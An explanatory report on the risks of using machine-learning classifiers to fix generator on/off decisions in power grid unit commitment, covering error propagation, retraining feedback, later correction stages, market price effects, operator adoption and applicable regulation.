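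A classifier can respond only to changes that appear in its inputs. Ramesh and Li's classifier receives only demand at each bus, so it can't respond to a change in fuel prices. Park and colleagues include generators' offers, output limits and initial status, but assume a fixed network. Xavier's shifted tests didn't change the network either, although an outage can make new line limits necessary.

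Operators know about some changes in advance. If a plant closes for maintenance, they can ignore the predictions for that plant and let the solver decide whether the units likely to replace it should be on or off. For less obvious changes, they could measure how far today's inputs are from the nearest training case and solve the full problem when the distance is too large.

Confidence can also help if the operator fixes only predictions above an absolute cut-off. RACLearn's confidence measure tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs, so the operator would usually fix fewer predictions on an unusual day. An operator who always fixes the most confident 70% of predictions will fix just as many on an unusual day as on an ordinary one.

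### Yesterday's schedule limits today's choices

Most tests treat each case separately. On a real grid, a generating unit that started late yesterday may have to stay on this morning, so a wrong decision can cause problems the next day.

In the three-generator system, wrongly fixing B off in hour 3 makes the solver start B in hour 4 instead of hour 2. B has to run for three hours, so it must stay on for the first two hours of the next day. Demand in the first of those hours is 70 MW, but A and B together produce at least 80 MW, so the solver has to switch A off and run B at 60 MW and C at 10 MW. That hour costs $2,400 instead of $1,400.

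A classifier that receives only the demand forecast would again predict that B is off in hour 1, as it is in the best schedule on every other day. Because of the previous day's error, fixing B off in that hour now violates its minimum up time and makes the problem infeasible.

Fritz and colleagues include how many hours each unit has been on or off among their inputs, which should help. They suggest that reusing past schedules worked worse on the Irish system than in earlier 24-hour tests partly because errors can build up over a 72-hour schedule. To measure how errors build up across days, researchers would need to run the days in order and start each from the state in which the previous schedule ended.

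Retraining on schedules from reduced problems can also make an error permanent. Suppose B was on at 6 p.m. on 8 of 100 similar days, so the classifier gives it a probability of 0.08. The operator fixes B off because this is below the threshold of 0.1, then saves the schedules as training data. After another 100 such days, B has been on for only 8 of 200, and its probability drops to 0.04. Turning B on may still have been the best choice on 8% of the new days, but the solver never had that option and reported every schedule as optimal.

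To avoid this, an operator could solve the full problem for a random sample of past days, when there is no deadline, and retrain only on those schedules. Warm starts carry less of this risk because the solver can change the predicted decisions.

### What later stages can correct

After the day-ahead schedule is set, MISO can still turn on more units in two later runs, both of which RACLearn speeds up. The first is the reliability commitment for the next day, in which MISO replaces customers' bids with its own demand forecast. The second is the look-ahead commitment for the next three hours. Real-time dispatch then adjusts the output of units already running, and reserves cover sudden failures.

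How much these stages can correct depends on how quickly the missing unit can start. Suppose B needs four hours' notice. The operator also has a fast unit, D, which normally stays in reserve and can supply 20 MW at $200 per megawatt-hour. The table shows what happens if the operator has wrongly fixed B off in hour 3.

| When the operator finds the mistake | Response | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|
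| Before publishing the day-ahead schedule | Release B and solve again | $10,300 |
| In the reliability commitment | Start B in hour 2 and keep C on as already scheduled | $11,000 |
| Three hours ahead | Run D at 10 MW, since B can't start in time | $14,100 |
| Three hours ahead, with D out of service | Leave 10 MW of demand unserved | $12,100 |

The reliability run prevents the shortage but doesn't recover the whole cost, because C has to keep running at its minimum of 10 MW in hours 2 and 3. Using D also serves everyone, but it takes half of D's reserve, so the operator has less left to replace another generator if one fails.

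Committing an unnecessary unit is harder to correct than leaving out a needed one, because both later runs have to keep every unit that an earlier run committed. They can still add a missing unit if it can start in time.

NYISO is developing a tool that could correct both kinds of mistake. The FERC programme describes it as a way to commit additional slow-starting units after the day-ahead market and to adjust existing schedules. It could also protect against errors unrelated to machine learning, such as a poor demand forecast.

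The later runs are a weaker safeguard if the same classifier also fixes decisions in them, because it could repeat the wrong "off" that those runs were supposed to catch. An operator could reduce this risk by not fixing slow-starting units, or at least by setting stricter thresholds for fixing them, since the look-ahead run can't start them in time.

### Higher costs are likelier than blackouts

A wrongly fixed on/off decision can cause a shortage only if reserves are insufficient and the later stages miss the error or find it too late. Errors that only raise costs don't require these conditions, so they are probably much more common. They can also shift far more money than they add to generation cost.

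The mildest mistake in the three-generator system leaves B off in hour 2, and C replaces it. This raises generation costs by $900. But if the market price equals the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour, the price rises from $30 to $60, and customers pay $7,800 for that hour instead of $3,900. Generator A receives $3,000 of the increase, although its output and costs haven't changed.

An unnecessary unit can have the opposite effect. If C runs at its minimum in hour 2 alongside A and B, A has to drop to 90 MW, and the price falls to $20. B and C lose money because their costs are higher than the price. American markets generally make up such losses through a separate payment to the generators, which is $700 here. Customers pay less in total, but A loses the $1,000 it would have earned above its running costs.

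A mistake can matter to a generator's owner even when it hardly affects total cost. In the earlier example, replacing B with the almost identical unit B2 added only $11 to the cost of the schedule, but B's owner would lose the sale of 110 MWh. If the classifier was trained on past schedules that happened to favour B2, B's owner could lose sales this way every day.

These effects could be large in a real market. *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026) puts 2025 transactions in MISO's markets at more than $53 billion. A 0.1% price error across all of them would move $53 million a year between buyers and sellers.

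### What operators use

Public documents show that American grid operators have worked on these methods for years, but not that any of them relies on a classifier to fix commitments in production.

The method is appealing partly because operators repeat the calculation so often. Slides from FERC (2020) list one day-ahead run, two resource-reliability runs and 24 further reliability assessments a day. According to the slides, MISO stores two to three terabytes of unit commitment data a year, but each new solve starts from scratch.

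Much of the testing has involved MISO. *Approximate Mixed-Integer Programming Solution with Machine Learning Technique and Linear Programming Relaxation* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2019) used decision trees to turn fractional solutions into on/off decisions for MISO's day-ahead cases. Argonne's *Artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning* reports that an early version of the laboratory's method was tested successfully at MISO. Argonne says the current version is about 12 times as fast as conventional methods.

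HIPPO, the research solver tested on MISO's problem, fixed variables using values from a fractional solution "enhanced by machine learning", according to slides from FERC (2020). Other slides from FERC (2020) show that HIPPO ran this search at the same time as several attempts at the full problem with different solver settings. A wrong value therefore wastes some computing time but doesn't prevent another search from finding a better schedule.

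At the time, MISO itself planned to give the solver hints rather than fix decisions. FERC's *Experience and Future R&D on Improving MISO* (2020) lists proposals to take hints about variables and line limits from the latest available schedule.

The uses that operators described more recently are mostly in forecasting and risk assessment.

| Organisation | Tool | Status | Does it fix commitments? |
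|---|---|---|---|
| MISO | Machine-learning model that combines demand forecasts | Under assessment in 2026 | No |
| MISO | Machine-learning risk predictor | Unfinished in late 2025 | No |
| ISO New England | Statistical model of forecast uncertainty | Presented in 2025 | No |
| NYISO | Tool for changing commitments after the day-ahead market | In development in 2026 | No, it proposes changes to operators |
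| GE Vernova, a software supplier | Classifier that drops line limits and other constraints | Research in 2026 | No, it removes constraints |

The first, fourth and fifth entries come from the 2026 FERC programme. In tests over a limited period, MISO's forecasting model reduced average error by 14% and peak-hour error by more than 40%. Better forecasts could prevent some bad schedules without restricting the solver's options. GE Vernova reports cutting solving time by up to 87%, but its summary doesn't include the average reduction or the rate of missed limits.

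RTO Insider reported on the unfinished risk predictor, and FERC's *Docket No. AD10-12-016* (2025) lists ISO New England's uncertainty work. Zheng's *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* emphasises forecasting and the automation of business processes at ISO New England.

PJM, which runs the largest American market, and the Texas operator ERCOT have no presentations on unit commitment software in the 2026 programme, which also doesn't cover the French operator RTE. These operators may use tools they haven't presented there. RACLearn's tests used RTE's network, but that isn't evidence that RTE uses RACLearn.

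Lin, Chen and colleagues, most of whom work for State Grid companies in Sichuan, China, argue that it is hard to persuade operators to replace a solver with a black box whose schedules might break physical constraints. Their method fixes the predicted commitments only if they pass a feasibility check, and otherwise uses them only as a warm start.

### Which rules apply

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires transmission operators to assess whether the next day's plans would exceed the system's operating limits. The same standard, TOP-002, requires organisations that balance supply and demand to have a plan covering expected commitments, demand and reserves. These requirements apply whatever software produces the plan. If an operator used a classifier, a solver's report that the reduced problem is optimal would not be enough to meet them.

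The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing and operating electricity supply. The act's introductory text describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A classifier that only speeds up cost minimisation probably falls outside this category. One that drops line limits is harder to classify if nobody checks the resulting flows, because a mistake could overload a line.

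The act also exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision. There would be a stronger case for exempting a warm start than for exempting fixing the decisions, because the solver can still discard a warm start.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.
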